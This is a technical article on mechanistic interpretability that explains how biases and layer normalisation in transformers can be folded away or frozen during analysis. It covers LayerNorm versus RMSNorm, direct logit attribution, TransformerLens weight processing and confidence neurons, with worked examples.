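# Leaving out biases and layer normalisation when analysing transformers

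## What biases and layer normalisation do in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what procedure a trained neural network follows by studying its weights and the numbers it computes as it runs. Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models. Researchers usually shorten a transformer's long equations before analysing them, and they tend to leave out biases and layer normalisation. Biases are vectors of learned constants that the model adds at various points, regardless of the input. Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size before the next part of the model uses it.

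In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out a notation for transformers that leaves out biases and layer normalisation. They considered these omissions "more superficial" than their other simplification, studying models with only attention layers. Other researchers have since argued that layer normalisation does some computation itself, and some prefer to change the model so that nothing has to be left out.

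### From tokens to logits

A decoder-only transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. In the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that is standard in interpretability research, each vector has 768 entries. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

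After the embedding, the model keeps one vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Every attention head and MLP layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and all the outputs added so far.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Each has four weight matrices. Write $x_i$ for the vector that enters the head at position $i$. The query matrix gives $q_i = W_Q x_i$, the key matrix gives $k_j = W_K x_j$, and the dot product of the two, divided by a constant, scores how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. The softmax function turns the scores for one query into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts something from each earlier position, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the weighted average back to the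 width of the residual stream:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it takes information from, while its values and output weights determine what information it passes on. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs together.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. There are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions.

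After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2), and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Because matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, if $W_U$ acted directly on the residual stream, any logit would split exactly into a contribution from the embedding, one from each head and one from each MLP layer. This exact split is a large part of the appeal of the shortened equations.

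A circuit is a set of components and connections that, according to whoever proposes it, carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example in the work of Elhage and colleagues takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the position after it. The second, an "induction head", uses this to find what followed the current token last time, and raises the logit of that token. (Elhage and colleagues also use "circuit" more narrowly, for the query-key and output-value halves of a single head.)

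Researchers look for circuits and test them by changing a model's internal activations as it runs. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and see what changes. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, replace an internal activation with the one from another input, and measure the change in the output. For example, they might run the model on "The capital of Italy is" with an activation taken from "The capital of France is". If the logit for "Paris" rises, that activation carried information about the country.

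An ordinary attention head always has to attend to something, because its attention weights must sum to one. Trained models often have an attention sink, which is a token (usually the first) that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation as a way to speed up training. For a vector $x$ with $n$ entries, in the form that transformers use,

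$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} x_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} (x_k - \mu)^2}$$

The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. LayerNorm computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ separately for every vector. The older batch normalisation uses fixed estimates once training is over, which makes it far easier to analyse. The divisor $\sigma$, which depends on the input, is called the normalisation scale, and most of the dispute is about it. Implementations also add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to prevent division by zero, as Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) note in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*. In GPT-2, $\epsilon$ is 0.00001.

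RMSNorm is the leaner variant. It divides by the root mean square, subtracts no mean and usually has no bias:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} x_k^2}$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that LayerNorm worked because of its rescaling and that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. They replaced LayerNorm in a range of models with RMSNorm, which rescales without subtracting the mean. In a recurrent English–German translation model, LayerNorm scored 22.6 and 23.6 on two test sets (in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations), and RMSNorm scored 22.4 and 23.7. RMSNorm cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent across their models. When a vector's mean is already zero, the two operations give the same result, apart from LayerNorm's bias.

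Most current language models place the normalisation at the entrance to each half of a layer, an arrangement known as pre-norm:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x'))$$

One more normalisation follows the last layer, so the logits are $W_U\,\mathrm{LN}_f(x_{\text{final}})$. The attention and MLP layers receive a normalised copy of the residual stream, while the stream itself remains a plain sum. The original 2017 transformer used post-norm instead, which normalises the sum after each addition, so the residual stream did not remain a plain sum. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, traced an instability in training to that placement. In their experiments, pre-norm models trained without the warm-up phase of small learning rates that post-norm models needed.

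GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorms, two in each of its 12 layers and one at the end. Each computes a separate normalisation scale at every token position, so an input of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, produces 25,600 scales.

### A worked example

Take a residual stream with only four entries, $x = (1, 3, 5, 7)$, and set the gain to one and the bias to zero. The mean is 4, which leaves $(-3, -1, 1, 3)$. The squares of these average 5, so the standard deviation is 2.236, and LayerNorm returns $(-1.342, -0.447, 0.447, 1.342)$. Now double the input to $(2, 6, 10, 14)$. The mean becomes 8 and the standard deviation 4.472, and the output is the same as before. (With GPT-2's $\epsilon$ in the formula the agreement is not quite perfect, but in this example $\epsilon$ moves the scale only in the sixth decimal place.)

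RMSNorm turns the same $x$ into $(0.218, 0.655, 1.091, 1.528)$, and doubling $x$ doesn't change this output either. Adding 10 to every entry of $x$ changes RMSNorm's output to $(0.776, 0.917, 1.058, 1.199)$ but leaves LayerNorm's unchanged, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean.

Ba and colleagues note that rescaling a single input does not change LayerNorm's output. In their original version, rescaling all of a layer's weights together also had no effect, because normalisation came after the multiplication by those weights. A pre-norm transformer normalises before the multiplication, so the size of the query, key, value and MLP matrices does affect the output.

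Suppose the $x$ above is the sum of $a = (1, 3, 1, 3)$ from the embedding and $b = (0, 0, 4, 4)$ from an attention head. Subtracting each vector's mean gives $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$ and $(-2, -2, 2, 2)$. After division by 2.236, the next layer receives entries of size 0.447 from the embedding and 0.894 from the head.

Doubling both the embedding and the head's output leaves the normalised result unchanged. Doubling only the head's output raises the standard deviation to 4.123. After normalisation, the head's entries then have size 0.970, a gain of about 8 per cent for twice the output. The embedding's entries drop to 0.243, a loss of nearly half, although the embedding itself has not changed. The next layer's input therefore depends on each component's share of the residual stream's length, but not on the length itself. Calculations that treat $a$ and $b$ separately generally keep the scale at its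 recorded value, here 2.236 (a frozen scale), and so leave out this interaction.

Length still matters further along the stream, because the longer the running sum is, the less a later addition of a given length counts. Nothing in a pre-norm model shrinks this sum, and its length tends to grow with depth, as *The Unseen Bias* (2025) notes. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes growth that can be exponential over the layers. A head in layer 10 will therefore usually have a smaller share of the total than a head in layer 2 that adds a vector of the same length.

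### Where biases occur

A bias can follow almost any matrix multiplication in the model, and LayerNorm has one of its own. Published equations do not always show them all. Those of Xiong and colleagues, for instance, give the MLP layer two biases and LayerNorm one, and write the attention layer with none. The full inventory, with the number of entries each bias has in GPT-2 small, is this:

| Bias | What the model adds it to | Entries in GPT-2 small |
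|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value biases | each head's queries, keys and values | 2,304 per layer |
| Attention output bias | the summed output of a layer's heads | 768 per layer |
| MLP input bias | the neurons, before their non-linear function | 3,072 per layer |
| MLP output bias | the output of the MLP layer | 768 per layer |
| LayerNorm bias ($\beta$) | the normalised vector | 1,536 per layer, plus 768 in the final LayerNorm |
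| Unembedding bias | the logits | none |

The counts follow from the model's dimensions and from a bias in every linear layer of the attention and MLP parts, which is the default in the GPT-2 code of EasyDeL, a third-party library. They total 102,144 parameters, less than 0.1% of the model's roughly 124 million.

The effect of a bias depends on where it sits in the model. An output bias adds the same vector to the residual stream at every position of every text. An MLP input bias shifts the point at which a neuron becomes active, so it can change how the neuron responds to the rest of its input. The LayerNorm bias passes through the next weight matrix, so it acts as an additional bias on all of a layer's queries, keys and values, or on all its neurons. Analysts often fold it into that layer, which means merging it with the neighbouring parameters without changing any prediction.

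Some early evidence suggests that models can do without LayerNorm's gain and bias vectors. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) compared ordinary LayerNorm with a version that had neither, and the simpler version performed no worse on six of eight datasets. But those models trained without the vectors from the start. The comparison does not show what would happen if someone deleted the vectors from a model that had trained with them, since that model may have come to depend on them.

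### Which models have which parts

GPT-2 uses pre-norm LayerNorm with gain and bias, and has biases throughout its attention and MLP layers. Newer open-weight models have dropped much of this. Most of those released after 2023 use RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), which names the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

Developers removed biases more gradually. Alibaba's first *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) removed them from most layers but kept them on queries, keys and values, in the belief that they helped the model extrapolate. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) removed those too and introduced QK normalisation, which normalises the queries and keys inside each head, to keep training stable. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, compared the code of several such models with that of Meta's Llama in the Hugging Face library, where Llama's attention layers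 have no biases by default. Of 164 language-model architectures in the library, 47 take at least one core block of code from Llama, though Türkoğlu cautions that this partly reflects how the library's maintainers write code.

gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, is a prominent exception to the trend. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes RMSNorm in the pre-norm position, "similar to GPT-2", but NVIDIA's *GPT OSS* documentation lists bias terms in the linear layers. The models also have a kind of bias not listed in the table above, a learned number in the denominator of each head's softmax. Because of this number, the weights on actual tokens can sum to less than one, so the head can in effect attend to nothing. OpenAI likens this bias to an attention sink.

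Models also differ in where they normalise. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) describes how Google's Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each attention and MLP layer, and Türkoğlu found that OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises only the outputs. The pre-norm equations above therefore fit Llama, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, but not Gemma 2 or OLMo 2. The difference matters when splitting the residual stream into contributions. A model that normalises an attention layer's output divides the sum of that layer's heads by a common scale, so what one head adds to the stream already depends on what the other heads in the layer produced.

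## The view that they can be set aside: what is exact and what is approximate

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues contained LayerNorm. An appendix to their paper, "Handling Layer Normalization", explains that the models normalise the residual stream every time a layer reads from it, and that only the equations leave this out. The defence of this omission is mostly algebraic. Apart from dividing by the scale, everything LayerNorm does is a fixed linear operation or the addition of a constant, and an analyst can move these into neighbouring weights without changing what the model computes. Most biases are just as easy to move. The scale remains, as one number per normalisation per token position, and the case for setting LayerNorm aside depends on how much harm ignoring it does.

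### What the shortened equations make possible

Take a model with one attention layer and no MLP layer, and write $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$. Without biases and normalisation, the logits at position $i$ are

$$W_U\Big(e_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_O W^h_V\, e_j\Big) \;=\; W_U e_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_O W^h_V\, e_j$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. Elhage and colleagues call this multiplying-out "path expansion", because each term on the right follows one path from a token to the logits. The first term is the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so all it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack", for instance). Every other term goes through one head.

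With biases and layer normalisation left out, the matrices in a head's term multiply together into a table, $W_U W^h_O W^h_V W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. The table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry shows how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. A second table, $W_E^\top W_Q^{h\top} W^h_K W_E$, gives the attention score between any two tokens, ignoring their positions. An analyst can compute both tables from the weights alone. For a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but every entry has a plain meaning.

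Elhage and colleagues got real findings from these tables. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, the eigenvalues of the first table suggested that 10 of the heads mainly copy, so attending to a token raises the logit of that token and of similar ones. The tables also explained why a single head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the mistaken "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". One table determines where the head attends, the other determines what it then predicts, and neither depends on the full combination.

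With two layers of 12 heads each, the expansion has 13 × 13 = 169 terms: the direct path, 24 paths through one head, and 144 paths through a head in each layer. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that the 144 two-head paths mattered little in the small models it studied. Depth mainly affected attention, because first-layer outputs change the queries and keys of second-layer heads. The paper explained induction heads by applying the same expansion to the attention scores.

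One non-linear step remains, since the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ depend on the input through a softmax. Elhage and colleagues deal with it by imagining two runs of the model. The first records the attention weights, and the second holds them at those values, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. Fixing a normalisation scale is the same kind of step. However, the second table explains where the recorded attention weights came from, while nothing in the shortened equations explains where the scale came from.

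### Folding LayerNorm into the next layer

Subtracting the mean looks like an operation that depends on the input, but it is a multiplication by a fixed matrix. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be the vector whose $n$ entries are all one. The mean of $x$ is $\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}^\top x$, so

$$x - \mu\mathbf{1} = \Big(I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big)x = Px$$

$P$ is a projection, since applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. It removes the component of $x$ along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and leaves the rest unchanged. In GPT-2 small, every layer therefore reads from a 767-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream.

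Multiplying by the gain entry by entry is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix with $\gamma$ on its diagonal. Suppose the next layer has weights $W$ and bias $b$. Then

$$W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,W'x + b', \qquad W' = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P, \qquad b' = b + W\beta$$

$W'$ and $b'$ are constants that an analyst can calculate once and use for every input. The scale $\sigma(x)$ is the only part of LayerNorm not absorbed into them.

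The two routes give the same number for the four-entry stream from before, $x = (1, 3, 5, 7)$. Suppose LayerNorm has gain $(2, 1, 1, 1)$ and bias $(0.5, 0, 0, 0)$, and the next layer has a single output with reading weights $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ and no bias of its own. The ordinary route normalises $x$ to $(-1.342, -0.447, 0.447, 1.342)$, applies the gain to get $(-2.683, -0.447, 0.447, 1.342)$, and adds the bias, which changes the first entry to $-2.183$. The reading weights then add the first and last entries to give $-0.842$.

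For the folded route, we first multiply the reading weights by the gain, which gives $(2, 0, 0, 1)$. Their mean is 0.75, and subtracting it leaves $(1.25, -0.75, -0.75, 0.25)$. The dot product of these weights with the raw $x$ is $1.25 - 2.25 - 3.75 + 1.75 = -3$. Dividing by the scale, 2.236, gives $-1.342$, and adding the folded bias of 0.5 gives $-0.842$ again.

An analyst can also remove the mean before LayerNorm, by centring what earlier layers write into the stream. Guo and colleagues worked out when this is possible in any neural network. Replacing a layer's weights $W$ with $PW$ makes each column sum to zero. If the bias is centred too, the layer's output has a mean of zero for every input. Mean subtraction in a LayerNorm that reads this output then has no effect, so RMSNorm can replace the LayerNorm.

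Tracing a LayerNorm's input backwards through the network shows whether its mean subtraction can be folded into earlier weights. If the input comes from a linear layer, the fold works, because that layer's weights can be centred. If the input has been multiplied by a constant, the layer before the multiplication must be checked. If it is a sum, every branch must be checked, since the sum of vectors with mean zero also has mean zero. The fold generally fails if a non-linear function such as ReLU or softmax, or a concatenation of vectors, comes directly before the LayerNorm. The residual stream of a pre-norm transformer is a sum of embeddings and linear outputs, so the fold works there.

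Guo and colleagues found that most LayerNorms in widely used architectures also qualify for conversion, which sped up inference by 2 to 12 per cent without changing the predictions. They also proved that training with centred weights and RMSNorm follows the same course as training the original model. The claim that an analyst can set mean subtraction aside is therefore proven, and it does not depend on the model or text being studied.

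### Folding the biases

Elhage and colleagues point out that a model without biases can always simulate one that has them. Add a dimension to the input whose value is always 1, and give the weight matrix an extra column containing the bias:

$$\begin{pmatrix} W & b \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = Wx + b$$

Appending a constant 1 to the input vector lets the bias be written as part of the weight matrix. This is exact, though it moves the bias more than it removes it. In a model with LayerNorm, the 1 has to be appended after normalisation, because LayerNorm would otherwise rescale it along with the other entries.

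Value biases allow a simplification that goes further. With a bias $b_V$ on its values, a head's weighted average becomes

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_V x_j + b_V) \;=\; \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j \;+\; b_V \sum_j A_{ij} \;=\; \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j \;+\; b_V$$

because the attention weights sum to one. Wherever the head attends, the bias comes through whole, and the output matrix turns it into the constant vector $W_O b_V$. The constants from all the heads in a layer can join the layer's output bias:

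$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_h W_O^h\, b_V^h$$

Each head's output then depends only on what it attends to. The step requires attention weights that sum to one. In gpt-oss, the weights on actual tokens can sum to less than one, so a value bias would contribute an amount that varies with the input.

Folding a value bias does not change the model's predictions, but it can change the result of ablating a head. Before folding, setting the head's averaged values to zero also removes its bias. After folding, the bias belongs to the whole layer, so the same ablation leaves it in place.

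Elhage and colleagues add that biases in attention-only models "mostly multiply out to functionally be biases on the logits". An output bias reaches the unembedding along the direct path, and in the shortened equations it shifts the logits by the same amount on every text. Biases that reach a head's queries and keys are exceptions because they enter the attention scores.

In the full model, the final LayerNorm divides an output bias by the same scale as the rest of the residual stream, so the bias shifts the logits less when the stream vector has a larger norm. The final LayerNorm's own bias is added after that division, so its effect on the logits is constant.

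### Why the scale affects all paths equally, and where that stops helping

Multiplying a vector by a number before a matrix gives the same result as multiplying by it afterwards. If the stream at some position is a sum of components $c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m$, the next layer therefore receives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}W'x = \frac{1}{\sigma}W'c_1 + \frac{1}{\sigma}W'c_2 + \dots + \frac{1}{\sigma}W'c_m$$

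with the same $\sigma$ under every term. Elhage and colleagues describe the scale as "a variable reweighting of the set of path terms" that pass through one normalisation. It cannot reverse the sign of a contribution, and if one component contributes twice as much as another before the division, it still does afterwards. At the final normalisation the scale divides all the logits at a position by the same number (leaving aside the constant from the bias), which makes the prediction sharper or flatter without changing which token comes first.

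The best argument for dropping the scale is that a researcher who wants to know which heads favour "Paris" over "Rome" at a given position, and in what proportions, gets the same answer with or without it.

The argument is weaker for paths that pass through different normalisations. Take a model with two attention layers, with $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for the scales before each layer and $\sigma_f$ for the final one. A path that ends in the logits at position $i$ picks up these divisors:

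| Path | Divisor |
|---|---|
| Direct path | $\sigma_f(i)$ |
| First-layer head attending from $i$ to $j$ | $\sigma_1(j)\,\sigma_f(i)$ |
| Second-layer head attending from $i$ to $j$ | $\sigma_2(j)\,\sigma_f(i)$ |
| First-layer head moving information from $j$ to $k$, then second-layer head from $k$ to $i$ | $\sigma_1(j)\,\sigma_2(k)\,\sigma_f(i)$ |

Two second-layer heads that read the same position share all their divisors, so comparing them is fair. A first-layer head and a second-layer head share only $\sigma_f(i)$. Which of them matters more depends on $\sigma_1(j)$ and $\sigma_2(j)$, which change from text to text and do not appear in the weights. Elhage and colleagues call this the main downside of their treatment. Recording the scales avoids the problem for a particular text. But the weight tables alone are not enough to rank paths in different layers, and being able to do so was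 much of their appeal.

The first layer is an exception because its LayerNorm receives only the token embeddings, so an analyst can normalise every row of the embedding matrix in advance. Elhage and colleagues did this for their one-layer tables, and the result is exact, including the scale. This works because their models add positional information only to the queries and keys. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream, so its first LayerNorm receives a different input for the same token at each of 1,024 positions, and one normalised vector per token is no longer enough.

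The equal-reweighting argument also assumes that the attention weights are fixed, but they depend partly on the scales. Without biases, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ contains the factor $1/(\sigma(i)\,\sigma(j))$. The query's scale $\sigma(i)$ divides every score for that query, so a smaller scale concentrates the attention on fewer positions. The key's scale $\sigma(j)$ varies between positions, so it can change which one gets the highest score.

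Something similar happens at the neurons of an MLP layer when there is a bias. In the worked example, the next layer receives $-3/\sigma + 0.5$, which is negative at the recorded scale of 2.236. If other components lengthened the residual stream until the scale passed 6, without changing the $-3$, the result would turn positive. With no bias, the sign would be the same at every scale. Dropping the biases first therefore makes the scale look more harmless than it is in the full model. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly on models without MLP layers, where this problem does not arise.

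They also suggested training future models with batch normalisation in place of LayerNorm. Batch normalisation, with its fixed estimates, folds completely into the neighbouring weights, so the shortened equations would exactly describe a model that used it. They expected this to work in transformers, apart from some "implementational annoyances", but the paper has no experiment to support that. The algebra shows that only the scale is left over, but it can't show whether trained models use the scale.

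### Frozen scales and direct logit attribution

Much interpretability work keeps the layer normalisation scale but freezes it. The researcher records the scale in one run and reuses that value when changing or removing part of the input to that normalisation.

The most common use of a frozen scale is direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component adds to a particular logit. The researcher records one run, splits the final residual stream into the embedding and the outputs of the heads and MLP layers, subtracts each one's mean, and divides each by the recorded final scale. The dot product of each result with a token's row of the unembedding matrix (with the gain folded in) is that component's contribution to the token's logit. Researchers often use the difference between two rows instead. For example, with the prompt "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to",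 the dot product with the row for "Mary" minus the row for "John" shows how much each component raises the logit for the right name relative to the wrong one.

TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording and editing what happens inside language models, has a function that does this. It uses the recorded scale because, according to its *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* page, the scale is "global across the entire residual stream". The four-entry example shows what would go wrong if each component were given a fresh LayerNorm. The stream was the sum of $a = (1, 3, 1, 3)$ from the embedding and $b = (0, 0, 4, 4)$ from a head. Normalised separately, with no gain or bias, they become $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$. The head's output is now the same size as the embedding, although it was twice as large after subtracting the means, and the two no longer add up to the normalised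 stream.

If $x$ is the final residual stream of a tiny model and the reading weights are one token's row of the unembedding matrix, the folded weights give $-1$ for the embedding and $-2$ for the head. Dividing these by the recorded scale gives $-0.447$ and $-0.894$, and adding the constant 0.5 gives the logit of $-0.842$. Direct logit attribution is therefore exact as a breakdown of this one run.

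Freezing the scale becomes an approximation when someone takes the $-0.894$ to mean that the logit would rise by 0.894 without the head. Without the head's output, the stream is $(1, 3, 1, 3)$, which has a standard deviation of 1, and the logit is $-1 + 0.5 = -0.5$. Removing the head raises the logit by only 0.342, because the embedding's contribution changes from $-0.447$ to $-1$. A component's direct effect is the change in the output when its contribution is removed just before the final normalisation and all other components are left unchanged. Here the direct effect is a rise of 0.342, which the frozen scale overstates by a factor of 2.6.

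The example exaggerates the problem because the head supplies most of the stream's length. A component of a real model usually supplies a much smaller share, so removing it changes the scale less. The error can still be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports a substantial average gap between direct logit attribution and the direct effect in GPT-2 small.

### How TransformerLens processes weights

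TransformerLens turns the algebra above into options that rewrite a model's weights. Through version 2 it applied four of them by default whenever a user loaded a model, so a good deal of published work rests on processed weights. The TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* page sets out what each one does:

| Option | What it does | Logits | Probabilities | With RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
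| `fold_ln` | merges LayerNorm's gain and bias into the next layer | same | same | gain only |
| `center_writing_weights` | removes the mean from everything that layers write to the stream | same | same | not valid |
| `center_unembed` | removes the mean, across the vocabulary, from the unembedding matrix | shifted | same | valid |
| `fold_value_biases` | merges value biases into the layer's output bias | same | same | valid |

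Only `center_unembed` changes the logits. It subtracts the same number from every logit at a position, though that number varies between positions. The softmax output stays the same, because $e^{l-c} = e^{l}e^{-c}$ and the factor $e^{-c}$ cancels when the softmax divides by the total. Differences between logits at the same position also stay the same. Centring makes attributions easier to read. A component that raises all 50,257 logits by 3 has no effect on the prediction, and after centring it no longer appears to favour any particular token.

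Centring the writing weights is valid only if the model subtracts the mean anyway. RMSNorm does not subtract it, so the component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ reaches the next layer and also counts towards the scale. For $x = (1, 3, 5, 7)$ and reading weights $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, RMSNorm with no gain gives $8/4.583 = 1.746$. Centring the weights that wrote $x$ would change the stream to $(-3, -1, 1, 3)$ and the result to zero, so the centred model is not equivalent to the original.

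The TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* page accordingly tells users to switch off both the centring and the bias folding inside `fold_ln` when a model uses RMSNorm. For the many recent models with RMSNorm and no biases, this leaves only the gain to fold, and the scale remains as it did with LayerNorm. (Normalisation of a layer's outputs, or of its queries and keys, resists folding for other reasons.)

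Version 3, released in April 2026, reversed the default. It leaves the weights as the developers published them, and users who want the old processing have to call `enable_compatibility_mode`. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, gives a reason that has more to do with software than with mathematics. Earlier versions rebuilt every supported architecture inside one common implementation, which made adding new models slow, and any difference from the Hugging Face version was a possible source of bugs. The new version runs the original Hugging Face code with its recording tools attached, which let the library grow from about two dozen model families to 48 architectures.

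Researchers do want folding for direct logit attribution. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* page warns that unprocessed weights give "different (wrong) attributions". In the worked example, a researcher who centred and scaled the two components correctly but used the unfolded reading weights $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ would get zero for both the embedding and the head, because the gain of 2 on the first entry would be missing. The same page recommends unprocessed weights to anyone who needs logits that match Hugging Face's, on the grounds that folding changes the weights. However, `center_unembed` shifts the logits, while folding contributes very little to the mismatch because the folded model computes the same function up to rounding.

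Rounding does matter at the low numerical precision that large models often run in. An equation that is exact for real numbers holds only approximately in 16-bit arithmetic, and TransformerLens' source code, *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, includes a warning against processing weights at reduced precision. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because a small router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks ("experts"). A tiny error can change which experts the router picks and produce a much larger error in the logits.

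TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page reports that in half-precision tests on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, the absolute error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002, and it suggests skipping the weight processing. The older loading code skips `fold_ln` for all mixture-of-experts models. Folding would still be algebraically valid, since the router and the experts all begin by multiplying the same normalised vector by a matrix.

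## The view that normalisation computes something of its own

Freezing the normalisation scale treats it as a by-product of the model's other computations. The opposing view is that trained models contain components that mainly change the scale, so freezing it hides part of the algorithm. The best evidence for this view comes from a few neurons in the last layer of several language models. There is also theoretical work, mostly on small networks and hand-built constructions, on how much a network could compute by normalising.

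### How an unread direction can change the prediction

Suppose a model has two tokens in its vocabulary and three entries in its residual stream. The unembedding matrix uses the first entry as evidence for token A and the second as evidence for token B, and ignores the third. For simplicity, the final normalisation divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a gain of 20, without subtracting the mean.

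If the stream is $(3, 4, 0)$, its length is 5 and the logits are 12 and 16. The gap of 4 gives token B a probability of 0.98. If a neuron then adds 12 to the third entry, the length becomes $\sqrt{9 + 16 + 144} = 13$ and the logits fall to 4.62 and 6.15. The gap shrinks to 1.54, which lowers token B's probability to 0.82. The neuron has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature to 2.6, which means dividing all the logits by 2.6 before the softmax.

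An analysis that freezes the scale would miss this effect. Direct logit attribution gives the neuron a contribution of zero to both tokens. If an analyst deletes the 12 but keeps the scale at 13, the gap stays at 1.54, so the neuron appears to do nothing.

A neuron like this can be useful because training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Without the neuron, the loss is 0.018 when the leading token, B, is correct and 4.018 when it is wrong. With the neuron, the losses are 0.195 and 1.733. The neuron therefore raises the loss by 0.18 when B is correct and lowers it by 2.29 when B is wrong, so it lowers the average loss if B is wrong more than about 7 per cent of the time.

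### Confidence neurons

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that work in much this way. Katz and Belinkov had already noticed neurons in GPT-2 with very large output weights that seemed to have hardly any effect on the logits. This was odd because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should have shrunk any that had no use. Gurnee and colleagues rediscovered these neurons and named them entropy neurons, because increasing their activation had an unusually large effect on the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the tokens. They are also called confidence neurons.

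To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues used a measure from Gurnee and colleagues called LogitVar. Write $w$ for a neuron's output weights and $u_t$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where the variance runs over the whole vocabulary. A neuron that promotes a few particular tokens scores high. A neuron that shifts every logit by nearly the same amount scores close to zero, and the softmax cancels such a shift. Entropy neurons combine a low LogitVar with large output weights.

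The next step was to find out whether these neurons act through the final normalisation scale. Let $x$ be the final residual stream, $n_i$ the activation of neuron $i$, and $\bar n_i$ its average over a sample of text. Replacing the activation with its average changes the stream to

$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_i$$

Stolfo and colleagues then computed the model's loss in two ways. Write $\mathcal{L}(v; s)$ for the loss when the final LayerNorm divides the vector $v$ by the scale $s$:

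$$\text{full effect} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(x;\sigma(x)) - \mathcal{L}(x^{-i};\sigma(x^{-i}))\big|$$

$$\text{frozen-scale effect} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(x;\sigma(x)) - \mathcal{L}(x^{-i};\sigma(x))\big|$$

The two measurements differ only in whether the normalisation scale responds to the ablation. The paper calls the result the total effect if the scale responds and the direct effect if it is held fixed. This definition of direct effect is narrower than the usual one, which lets the final scale change. A last-layer neuron has only the final normalisation between it and the logits, so its direct effect in the usual sense is the same as the paper's total effect.

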